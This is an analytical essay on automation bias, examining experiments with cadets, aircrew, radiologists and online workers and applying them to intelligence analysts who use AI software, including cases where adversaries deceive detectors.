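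The lower pair of figures is a share of all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The higher pair is the better guide to how people respond to wrong advice, because it comes from a regression restricted to trials where the advice was wrong. That regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, background in AI and attitudes to AI.

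Even the higher pair understates how often people yielded when they had the chance. There were only two possible answers, so a participant whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to switch to. Kahn and colleagues do not report how often first answers were right in the scored rounds, but in practice the public were right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If those rates carried over, the results would look roughly like this:

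| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all easier trials with algorithmic advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials with a correct first answer (estimate) | 35% | 11% |
| Ended with the machine's wrong answer, as a share of wrong-advice trials (estimate) | 66% | 31% |

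The estimates in the last two rows could be far off, because the scored rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft, but they still help show what each measure includes. The last row is the over-reliance rate as defined earlier. The public's 66 per cent is close to the flight-simulator students' 65 per cent, but nearly three-quarters of the public's figure would be people who had chosen the wrong answer before they received any advice. This was hardly a factor for the students, whose gauges were easy to read.

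The cadets did at least twice as well as the public on all four measures. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public). However, it rests on only 20 trials in which a cadet switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, compared with 143 for the public.

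### The figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public, based on algorithm-aversion rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. These rates are poor evidence of rejection because they appear to include people who already agreed with the algorithm.

The problem is clearest in the cadets' results. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516 trials in which a cadet received algorithmic advice in an easier round. The advice was right in about half of them (258). They classed 229 of these trials as algorithm aversion, which they define as failing to switch to correct advice. But if cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice, then in about 199 of the 258 trials the cadet had given the recommended answer before seeing the advice. That leaves only about 59 trials in which a cadet could have rejected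 good advice, so in most of the 229 the cadet must have been agreeing with the algorithm.

A measure like this will be just under 50 per cent for almost any group that seldom changes its answers. The similarity between cadets and the public is therefore weak evidence about their attitudes to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, but agreement with the algorithm is a bigger problem than either. It remains unknown whether the cadets' resistance to bad advice also led them to reject good advice.

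### Other explanations for the cadets' advantage

Military education was only one difference between the two groups, and the most obvious alternative explanation is skill. The public got 52 per cent right in practice rounds with no time pressure. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so many of them were probably guessing. It is quite sensible for someone who is guessing to switch to the answer of an algorithm described as extensively tested, even if the algorithm turns out to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues chose the easier rounds because participants could verify the advice, but someone who cannot tell a tapered wing from a straight one could not have done so.

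In the larger study, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect practice scores. Skill therefore made a difference of about 7 points over the whole range of scores. At that rate, the 25-point gap in practice accuracy between cadets and the public would account for only about 2 points of the 10-point gap in the adjusted rates. Practice accuracy was also not a significant predictor in Kahn and colleagues' regression.

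This makes skill less convincing as a complete explanation but doesn't rule it out. Five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, because a person who guesses every time will get at least three right half the time. With such a crude test, skill appears to matter less than it does, and adjusting for the scores removes only part of the difference due to skill. The scores also reflect effort. The director of their course asked the cadets to take part, whereas polling companies recruited the public. Some of the public may have scored near chance because they were hardly trying, and people who are hardly trying may also accept whatever a screen suggests.

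A comparison with human advice raises a more serious doubt about whether AI training made the difference. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the public changed their answers 12.1 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm and 11.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst. For cadets the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. (Kahn and colleagues' summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for cadets, without explaining the difference, but cadets switch much less on either set of figures.) The cadets were about half as likely as the public to change their answers, whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. If they had learned to be wary of algorithms, their advantage should have been larger when the adviser was an algorithm. The results look more like general confidence in their own answers, which could come from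 skill, from military training in making decisions, or from the kind of person who applies to West Point.

The regression also suggests that lessons about AI do not explain the cadets' advantage. Cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of background in AI (0.41 against 0.25), but the index did not predict who would resist wrong advice. The index is rough, however, and combines two quiz questions with questions about programming, everyday apps and news. And if the effect of knowledge on reliance is nonlinear, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, a linear regression could miss it.

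That curve also complicates comparing the surveys, because Horowitz and Kahn collected their data in 2022 and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, that it is unclear how much the average person's understanding of AI has changed, and that the main difference between the groups is the cadets' training. They add that a public sample today would still be at an early stage of learning about AI.

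Their earlier findings make this defence less persuasive. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after algorithmic advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The peak was in the middle of the public's range of AI background in 2022, close to the average for the 702 young people. If ordinary use of chatbots has since given people more experience of AI, a public sample from 2025 would, on this curve, be past the peak and rely on algorithms less. The cadets' lead might then have been smaller. Kahn and colleagues say that some of the cadets' higher scores undoubtedly reflect greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. Repeating the experiment on the public would be a cheap way to find out.

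The regression also doesn't adjust for nationality, although the cadets attend an American academy and the public sample comes from nine countries. Nor does it account for West Point selecting its students before it trains them. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would separate the effects of selection and training better than comparing cadets with the public.

Horowitz and Kahn had originally argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for military personnel on this task. They wrote that relatively junior staff would identify the aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. The cadets' results are good evidence against that assumption, whatever the reason for the difference. The public's 18 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how often military personnel give up a correct answer on such a task.

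The inference is weaker for intelligence analysts. The cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet begun their careers. They had learned a simple rule for telling aircraft apart a few minutes before, so they had no more professional expertise in the task than the public did. An image analyst with ten years' experience of one country's air force should be better at noticing when a machine is wrong. But she may also have spent years using software that is nearly always right, which, on the attention view, would make her less likely to check its output. The experiment gave cadets advice that was wrong half the time, so it couldn't produce that kind of complacency.

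The study also made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so the cadets' 8 per cent is a rate for people who had already looked for themselves. Requiring an answer first effectively prevents people from skipping the task, but software that places its boxes as soon as a picture opens does not offer that protection.

### Operational aircrew and drone operators

In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) compared 37 French student military pilots (average age 24) with 37 pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons (average age 38). The older group had real experience of close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops.

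In each of 64 trials, the participant saw a description of a target and two satellite pictures of different places. One picture came from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and the participant had five seconds to choose between the pictures. Marchand and colleagues had expected the older aircrew to favour the AI, partly because some earlier research had found that older and more experienced people were more vulnerable to automation bias.

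| Stated reliability | Students choosing the human's picture | Operational aircrew choosing the human's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Human higher | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI higher | 37% | 28% |

When the two sources were equally reliable, the operational aircrew preferred the human. The students leaned the same way, but their preference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the groups (p = 0.08). Both groups generally chose the source with the higher reliability figure. The aircrew did so more consistently, but that difference was statistically significant only when the human had the higher figure.

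The experienced aircrew also treated the two sources less evenly than the students' results might suggest. They chose the less reliable source 28 per cent of the time when it was the human, but only 11 per cent when it was the AI. They may have been drawing on years of work with ground controllers, and may also have been slightly averse to the machine. Because the experienced group was on average 14 years older, the experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of age.

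Marchand and colleagues' task could not have detected most automation bias, so their conclusion that it was absent is too strong. They designed each pair of pictures so that people would be equally likely to choose either one, and scored only whose picture the participant chose. No choice counted as an error. Preferring a human source to a machine is also different from being willing to check the machine. An analyst might trust a colleague's report over software and still accept the software's output without checking it when she has nothing else.

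The experiment adds to the evidence that trained people use information about reliability. The Israeli analysts adjusted their criterion to it, the French aircrew used it in choosing a source, and cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. In each case the researchers supplied the information in a simple form just before the decision. An analyst may have only the manufacturer's figure, which was measured on other pictures.

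Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found a weaker response to reliability among professional drone operators. They randomly assigned 22 operators to a target-identification system that was either 90 or 70 per cent accurate, in the US Army's flight simulator. When the system reported a target, the operator had to verify it. The researchers wanted to establish a way to raise and lower trust in later experiments, but it did not work as intended. Although trust was somewhat higher with the more accurate system, the difference between the groups was not reliable.

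The experiment divided 22 people between two conditions, so it could have detected only a very large difference and is poor evidence that operators ignore accuracy. The gap in trust was wider among the most tired operators, who trusted the good system more and the bad one less. This is interesting if it holds up, because fatigue might be expected to make people discriminate less, but splitting so small a sample by fatigue leaves very few people in each group. Wilson and colleagues also had no untrained comparison group, so their experiment does not directly test whether operators over-rely less than other people.

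### Intelligence experience and other biases

The evidence above does not settle whether a career in intelligence itself makes people less prone to errors of judgement, but one well-known result suggests that it need not. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, found that intelligence agents showed larger framing biases than college students, meaning a greater tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes were described in different words. For example, a person might prefer a certain outcome to a gamble when told how many of 600 people each plan would save, but prefer the gamble when told how many would die, even though the outcomes are the same.

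The finding counts against the simple view that experienced professionals are generally more careful than students. Experience teaches people to grasp a situation quickly without working through every detail. This usually helps, but it could be a weakness when the details matter, such as when the software's mark is plausible but wrong. An analyst who has seen a hundred launchers in similar clearings may accept more readily than a student that the software has found another.

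That last step is speculative. The framing problems involved no machine, picture or source to check, and someone who chooses inconsistently between gambles can still check evidence carefully. Analysts are also trained to evaluate sources, a skill that framing problems barely use. The result is a reason not to assume that intelligence professionals are less biased than students, but it doesn't show how often they would accept a machine's error.

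## How simplified laboratory tasks differ from intelligence analysis

In a typical laboratory trial, a person sees one picture or a few gauges and responds within seconds, and the experimenter can score the answer immediately. Targets and machine errors are both common. An analyst who has to say whether a country has moved missiles to a new base may spend two weeks comparing satellite pictures, intercepts and a human source's report. Most of the sites she examines have no missiles, her software is usually right, and she may never find out whether her report was correct.

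Some of these differences should make her rely on the software more than laboratory participants do, and others less. The last column of the table is mostly inference, and the evidence is stronger for some rows than for others.

| | Typical experiment | Analyst's case | Likely effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds, or a minute or two | Hours to weeks | Lower, if she spends the extra time checking |
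| Sources | One picture or screen | Many, of varying quality | Lower if they are independent, higher if they are laborious to check |
| Own view beforehand | Usually none | Often a firm one | Lower, unless the machine agrees with it |
| Targets | Common | Rare | Fewer commission errors, more omission errors |
| Machine errors | 12 per cent of events in the flight simulator, half of the cadets' advice | Perhaps a few per cent | Higher |
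| Answer | Known, often with immediate feedback | Late, disputed or never known | Probably higher |

### The cost of checking the machine

Laboratory tasks and intelligence analysis can differ in how much effort it takes to check whether the machine is right. In the flight simulator, participants could check by glancing at a gauge. An analyst may have to find an older picture in an archive, ask another agency for the original of a translated intercept, or wait three days for a satellite to pass over again.

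Whether she should make the check depends on more than its cost. If the software is wrong with probability p, a check exposes an error with probability s, and an uncaught error costs L, then a check that costs k is worthwhile when

p × s × L > k

As an invented example, suppose the software is wrong about 2 per cent of pictures, a check exposes half of those errors, and each error that reaches a finished report wastes 200 hours of other people's work. Checking a picture then saves two hours of work on average, so a check is worth making if it takes ten minutes but not if it takes four hours.

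An analyst's checks take far more time than the students' glances, but her errors also do far more harm, and the formula alone isn't enough to tell which difference matters more. Some of what an experimenter would count as over-reliance might also be a sensible use of her time. To judge that, she needs a fair idea of p, which is hard to get if an adversary is choosing the errors.

In their review, Lyell and Coiera compared studies from health care with human-factors research of the kind Parasuraman and Manzey had brought together. They drew attention to verification complexity, which is how much a person has to look up and compare to check the machine. They also pointed out that researchers had no agreed way to study complexity. Some defined it as the mental demands of a task, while others measured difficulty by the share of people who got the task right.

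*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) describes an experiment that recorded how participants checked a computer's advice. In each scenario, 120 Australian medical students had to prescribe a list of drugs for an invented patient, leaving out any that would be harmful. Each list contained one dangerous drug. Sometimes the prescribing software warned about it, sometimes it missed that drug and warned against a safe one, and sometimes it was off. The students could open a reliable drug reference at any time. Simple scenarios had three drugs and three relevant facts about the patient, and complex ones had eight drugs and nine facts.

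Students who opened the reference spent 34 per cent of their time in it when the software was off, 27 per cent when the software was wrong and 18 per cent when it was right. They were also less likely to open the page on the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when the software was off. This is good evidence that an aid reduces checking even when checking is easy.

Complexity had less effect than Lyell and Coiera's idea might suggest. Students opened the page on the dangerous drug about as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier article on the same experiment, reports that complexity did not affect the number of automation-bias errors, although the researchers had expected it to.

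But students spent 34 per cent of their time in the reference in simple scenarios and only 20 per cent in complex ones. Given median completion times of 165 and 325 seconds, they spent about 55 seconds checking three drugs and 63 seconds checking eight, or about 18 and 8 seconds per drug. This estimate is rough, because the medians include scenarios in which students never opened the reference, but it suggests that they spent about the same time checking regardless of the number of drugs. If analysts behave similarly, they might spend little more time checking a case with forty sources than a case with four.

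Students often missed the dangerous drug even after opening the page that would have identified it. This happened with 46 per cent of students when the software was wrong and 35 per cent when it was off. The formula's s was therefore well below 1, even with a clear and reliable reference. Making the original evidence easier to reach lowers k, but it will not help an agency much if analysts then skim that evidence.

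The students who missed dangerous drugs reported a lower mental load than those who caught them. This fits poorly with the idea that they were too busy to check. They may have stopped trying, or the task may have felt easier because they had skipped part of it.

### The cost of disagreeing with the machine

An analyst who finds a mistake may still have work to do before she can overrule the software. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that the researchers had written but attributed to an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. If they judged a figure wrong, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

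Participants who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra effort. However, Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak. The same participants also changed fewer figures that were already right, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent compared with 66 per cent), although a regression that adjusted for other factors found no reliable difference.

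Beck and colleagues scored each person on seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones. For accuracy to rise by 2 points while people accepted more wrong figures, the rate of needless corrections must have fallen by about 5 points or more. In signal detection terms, participants demanded more evidence before saying the AI was wrong. The typing requirement therefore seems to have changed their response criterion (c), with little sign that it made them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

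The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of verification effort, because both groups had to read the same table to judge the figure. The typing requirement made disagreeing take more effort but left the effort of checking almost unchanged. Agencies can easily create the same imbalance, for example by requiring analysts to write a justification when they delete the software's mark but not when they leave it. Analysts would then probably delete fewer marks, both false and correct. Writing a justification takes much more effort than typing one number, so the effect at work could be larger than in the experiment.

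Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many errors the AI caused. Participants caught 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. People without AI might have struggled with those rules just as much.

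### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of trials contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did.

Professionals show a similar pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to only about 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported noticing. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one laboratory session.

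| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |

The values of c and d′ are calculated from the error rates. Radiologists needed more evidence to report a cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory. Their d′ was also lower in the clinic, but with only 100 readings there, this could easily be chance. The 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

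Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in the consequences of a false alarm. A false alarm in the clinic would send a healthy woman for more tests, which is a good reason to demand more evidence, but one in the laboratory had no consequences. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real. Their argument is persuasive against carelessness as an explanation, but it does not rule out a deliberate reluctance to raise false alarms.

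A much larger body of evidence supports the change in criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift, about 1.8 standard deviations, towards saying "no target" when targets were rare. They found no reliable change in d′. They also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, but this is weak evidence that the groups don't differ. The average shift is probably too high, because smaller studies reported more extreme shifts, a common sign that journals have published striking results selectively.

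### What rarity does to reliance

The low-prevalence experiments mostly tested people searching without a decision aid. When people use an aid, rare targets should affect commission and omission errors in opposite ways.

Suppose one picture in 100 contains a launcher, and software marks 90 per cent of the pictures with launchers and 5 per cent of those without (again, the numbers are invented). Out of 10,000 pictures, it correctly marks 90 and falsely marks 495. About 85 per cent of its marks are false, although its error rates seem low. An analyst who works with it for a month will learn to doubt its marks, so she should make fewer commission errors but may start to dismiss real launchers. The Israeli image analysts in Setter and colleagues' study reacted similarly when they learned that only a third of the marks were right.

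The analyst can trust the software far more when it leaves a picture unmarked. Only 10 of the 9,415 unmarked pictures contain a launcher, so she could skip them all and be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time. That experience teaches people to stop looking. Her reluctance to report something rare would make her even more likely to miss the launchers in those 10 pictures, because she would need stronger evidence before deciding that she had seen one.

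Machine errors can also be rare targets for someone reviewing software output. If one output in 100 is wrong, she may need a lot of evidence before she decides that she has found a mistake. In most experiments, machine errors are much more common, so that researchers have enough to count. For instance, four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong. Their participants had good reason to stay alert, so the experiment may understate how often people accept errors from a system that is nearly always right. No experiment described here tests this directly, but the possibility is consistent with Lyell and Coiera's finding that constantly accurate aids led to more errors.

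### Late and missing answers

Many laboratory participants learn after each trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the low-prevalence effect considerably larger, probably because people who are repeatedly told that "no target" was correct are reminded how rare targets are. Analysts seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate their tendency to miss targets. However, radiologists also rarely learn immediately whether they read a routine mammogram correctly, and they still missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic. They already knew that cancer was rare, just as an analyst knows that most clearings contain no launcher.

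The same lack of feedback keeps analysts from learning of the machine's mistakes, so it could reduce one source of error while increasing another.

On some questions, analysts cannot get immediate feedback because no one can yet verify the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, distinguish three kinds of analysis. Diagnostic tasks have a verifiable answer about the past or present, prognostic tasks require a prediction, and inferential tasks require an explanation of something when important data are missing. Image analysis is largely diagnostic, whereas all-source analysts spend much of their time predicting and explaining. According to the survey, people typically seek the most help from AI on prognostic tasks, perhaps because these involve many factors and a lot of uncertainty. This is a reason to expect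 all-source analysts to rely on AI more than participants in experiments with aircraft silhouettes do.

The survey also gives a reason to expect less automation bias among analysts. Users rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and experts often already have one. An analyst who has followed one country's missile force for years will notice a summary that contradicts what she knows, but she may be much less critical of one that agrees with her.

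### Experts on tasks from their own jobs

Ziadeh and Knoche examined studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give users reasons or evidence for their output. By their count, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. They noticed that the results depended on who took part and what they did:

| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise | 5 | 0 |
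| People with subject knowledge, on tasks unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts, on tasks like their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The first column adds up to ten, not nine, and the survey's list of the nine studies includes one of them twice, so the count is only approximate. The pattern is still striking, because if the four studies without automation bias were scattered at random among the table's fourteen, all four would land in the bottom row only about 3.5 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, however, because Ziadeh and Knoche looked for an explanation after seeing the results. The count also gives small studies, which can easily miss a real effect, the same weight as large ones.

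Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that poor motivation is a large part of the explanation. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and people put less thought into tasks that do not matter to them. But the experts in the bottom row also knew more about the subject, worked on familiar material and had more reason to care. Most of the studies that found automation bias also used prognostic tasks, which are harder. The survey cannot separate these causes. The middle row, which has people with subject knowledge and little motivation, does little to separate them either, because one of its tasks was labelling medical articles by topic, and medical students have no particular expertise in that.

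Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. This is only weak evidence that motivation was not the main cause, since the bonus was 75 pence for the most accurate tenth, or an average of 7.5 pence per person. Their results by type of error are more informative. Participants who caught most of the wrong digits were evidently paying attention, yet they missed most of the figures that broke the rules. More effort might not have helped them much if they did not understand the rules.

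Motivation affects related errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, but prevalence had more influence than rewards when the two conflicted.

Results from radiologists are the hardest for the motivation explanation to account for. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Wrong suggestions had a large effect even though these were professionals doing a task from their own field. Because nobody read the mammograms unaided, the falls in accuracy combine the benefit of good suggestions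 with the harm of bad ones. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, so a defender of the motivation explanation could argue that they too had little at stake.

Crowd-worker experiments therefore probably overstate how often analysts accept errors, but it is uncertain whether knowledge or motivation protects analysts. If it is knowledge, they will be most vulnerable when they start covering an unfamiliar country or weapon, whereas if it is motivation, the greatest risk will be in routine work on a subject they know well.

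### Effects on direction and on size

A decision aid can only make an analyst miss things that she would otherwise have found. In the flight simulator, students without the aid caught 97 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, so the aid could cause many misses. An analyst who receives 1,000 pictures and has time to open 100, chosen at random, will on average find at most 10 per cent of the targets that software would have missed. If the software leads her to miss all of these, her detection rate for such targets falls by at most 10 percentage points. The effect is in the same direction as in the simulator, but it cannot be nearly as large.

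Laborious checks and rare machine errors should make omission errors more common, while extra time, independent sources and a view formed beforehand should make them less common. These differences are much more likely to change the size of the laboratory effect than its direction. The direction could reverse if software saved analysts so much time on routine pictures that they examined the unmarked ones more thoroughly. The medical students give little reason to expect this, since they spent the smallest share of their time checking when the software was right.

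The direction of the difference between laboratory results and analysts' work is less certain for commission errors, in which people follow bad advice. When targets are rare and most of the software's marks are false, analysts may reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. A laboratory error rate from a system that is right at least half the time would then lead the agency to focus on the wrong problem. Software with few false marks should produce results closer to the laboratory's. An agency can tell which case applies by measuring the share of false marks on its own pictures.

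When all-source questions have no settled answer, researchers cannot establish the direction or size of an effect by counting errors. They can still observe whether analysts open the reports behind a summary, much as the prescribing experiment recorded when students opened the drug reference.

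## What changes when an adversary is trying to deceive the machine

Laboratory researchers usually distribute a machine's errors more or less at random, as in the West Point experiment, but an adversary has no reason to do so. A government hiding missiles wants the software to be wrong about launchers rather than fuel lorries. It also wants the software's answer to look right to the analyst, because an error the analyst notices at once doesn't help hide the missiles.

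### Errors that an opponent chooses

Suppose the machine is wrong on a share q of the items that matter, and the analyst catches a share k of those errors. (In the earlier formula for deciding whether to make a check, k was a cost.) The share of items on which an error gets through is

q(1 − k)

where 1 − k is the over-reliance rate. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Analyst catches 60% of errors (k = 0.60) | Analyst catches 20% of errors (k = 0.20) |
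|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong on 10% of items (q = 0.10) | 4% | 8% |
| Machine wrong on 30% of items (q = 0.30) | 12% | 24% |

As in the earlier formula for errors in reports, tripling the number of machine errors triples the number that get through, from 4 per cent of items to 12. If an opponent also chooses errors that look plausible to people, the figure rises to 24 per cent.

Professionals could over-rely on the machine much less than students and still let more errors through. The flight-simulator students caught about 35 per cent of the false directions. If a machine is wrong on 10 per cent of items, that catch rate would leave uncaught errors in 6.5 per cent of all items. Professionals who catch 60 per cent of the errors would reduce this to 4 per cent. But if an opponent creates the conditions in the bottom right of the table, the professionals would miss errors in 24 per cent of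 items, almost four times the students' figure. To get back to 4 per cent, they would have to catch 87 per cent of errors designed to get past them.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that k falls. Something that fools software may look odd to a person, in which case an analyst who looks at the picture would catch more errors than usual. The argument therefore depends on whether an opponent can fool both the software and the analyst with the same deception.

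### People judging fake videos with a machine's help

Experiments with deepfakes (videos manipulated with neural networks) give some idea of how often people and machines fail on the same items. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) recruited 304 people online to judge short videos, half of them fake. Fifty of the videos came from a 2019–2020 detection competition. Participants used a slider to rate their confidence that a video was real or fake. They then saw the estimate of the competition's winning detector and could move the slider again.

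The detector was wrong or undecided on ten of the 50 videos. The average of the participants' unaided answers was right on eight of those ten, so people could catch most of the detector's errors, at least collectively. An adversary would try to produce more videos like the other two, which neither the detector nor the average answer got right.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a larger overlap. They analysed ten datasets, including the one from Groh and colleagues, covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, who included dermatologists, colonoscopy specialists and members of the public judging reviews or headlines. They used the recorded answers to work out what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the machine's answer, settled every disagreement between the machine and a first person. The second person was right 71 per cent of the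 time when the machine was right, but only 47 per cent when it was wrong.

This difference probably understates the overlap. In disagreements, the first person had been wrong on the items the machine got right, so those items were presumably harder than average for people. The second person still did worse on the items the machine got wrong, which were presumably easier because the first person had got them right. Most of these errors arose without anyone trying to fool the machine, so an opponent would start with many errors that people and machines share.

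In Groh and colleagues' experiment, seeing the machine's answer raised the average share of videos that people identified correctly from 66 to 73 per cent. Participants spent a median of 22 seconds on their first answer and 3 seconds on the revision, and they switched between "real" and "fake" in only 12 per cent of trials.

However, the detector alone was right on 80 per cent of the same videos. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) gives the impression that people with the detector's help did better than the detector alone, because it compares their 73 per cent with 65 per cent for the detector. The 65 per cent is the detector's accuracy on all 4,000 videos in the competition's final test, most of which the participants never saw. On the videos they did see, a typical person with the detector's help was more accurate than a person without it, but less accurate than the detector alone. Only the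 averaged answers of many aided people were more accurate than the detector.

Two other videos, deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, come closer to an intelligence problem. The detector gave the Kim video only a 2 per cent chance of being fake and the Putin video only 8 per cent. After participants saw these estimates, the share who correctly identified the Kim video as fake fell from 56 to 34 per cent, and the share for the Putin video fell from 70 to 55 per cent. So at least 39 per cent of those who had been right about the Kim video, and at least 21 per cent of those who had been right about the Putin video, gave up a correct answer.

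Two videos are far too few to give a general rate, and both the fakes and the detector are now years out of date. But participants had an advantage over the detector on these videos. Groh and colleagues suggest that they could ask whether the leader spoke English or would say such a thing, while the detector had only images of faces. Many participants still deferred to it. An analyst who covers North Korea would have much more of this knowledge, and presumably more confidence in it.

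In Berger and colleagues' data, when the machine contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. Signal detection theory applies here too, with "accept the advice" in place of "target", and these averages give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. People were reluctant to change their answers, which protected them from most bad advice, but they were poor at recognising when the machine was right. Those who were better at the task without help did not differ systematically in their reluctance or in their ability to recognise good advice. This counts against assuming that people skilled in a subject are also good judges of a machine's advice about it.

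### Reliability figures and long runs of correct output

Telling analysts how reliable the software is may not protect them from deception. A reliability figure is an average over test cases, so it predicts the software's accuracy only on a similar mix of cases, and an opponent can change the mix.

Suppose that software is wrong on 2 per cent of 9,900 ordinary pictures and on 60 per cent of 100 pictures of sites that an opponent has prepared (again, the numbers are invented). That is 198 errors on the ordinary pictures and 60 on the prepared sites, so the software is right 97.4 per cent of the time overall. The agency could measure that figure correctly on its own pictures and see almost no sign that the software is wrong about most of the sites that matter. Analysts who adjust to a stated figure, as the Israeli image analysts did, would then demand too little evidence before accepting the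 software's answers about those sites.

Real detectors can fail this badly on unfamiliar material. *Warning*, an article on computer-generated speech, measures accuracy as the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Detectors scored 100 per cent on speech similar to their training data and 25 per cent on unfamiliar speech, where they often classified genuine clips as fake. People scored about 74 per cent. A buyer who saw only the test on familiar speech would conclude that human checking was pointless.

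A long run of correct outputs can mislead an analyst in the same way. Suppose she starts with no idea of the software's error rate and then sees 200 correct outputs in a row. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate such chances, the next output has a 1 in 202 chance of being wrong. If, as in the earlier example, a check exposes half of the errors and an uncaught error wastes 200 hours, the check saves about half an hour on average, so she would be right to skip one that takes four hours. But the rule applies only if the next picture resembles the previous 200. If she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that an opponent had prepared this picture to fool the software, the same check would save 10 hours on average.

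Opponents also have a reason to let such a run continue. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) points out that using a means of deception usually risks revealing it. A government with a double agent, for example, has to decide whether to use him now or save him for a more important occasion. An opponent who knows how to fool a detection system faces the same choice. If the opponent saves the method for a crisis, the software's record will look excellent until then, and the analysts will have had months of experience in which checks seemed unnecessary. Axelrod adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise.

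In February 1942, German warships escaped through the English Channel after British radar operators had grown used to interference and to explaining it as a harmless effect of atmospheric conditions.

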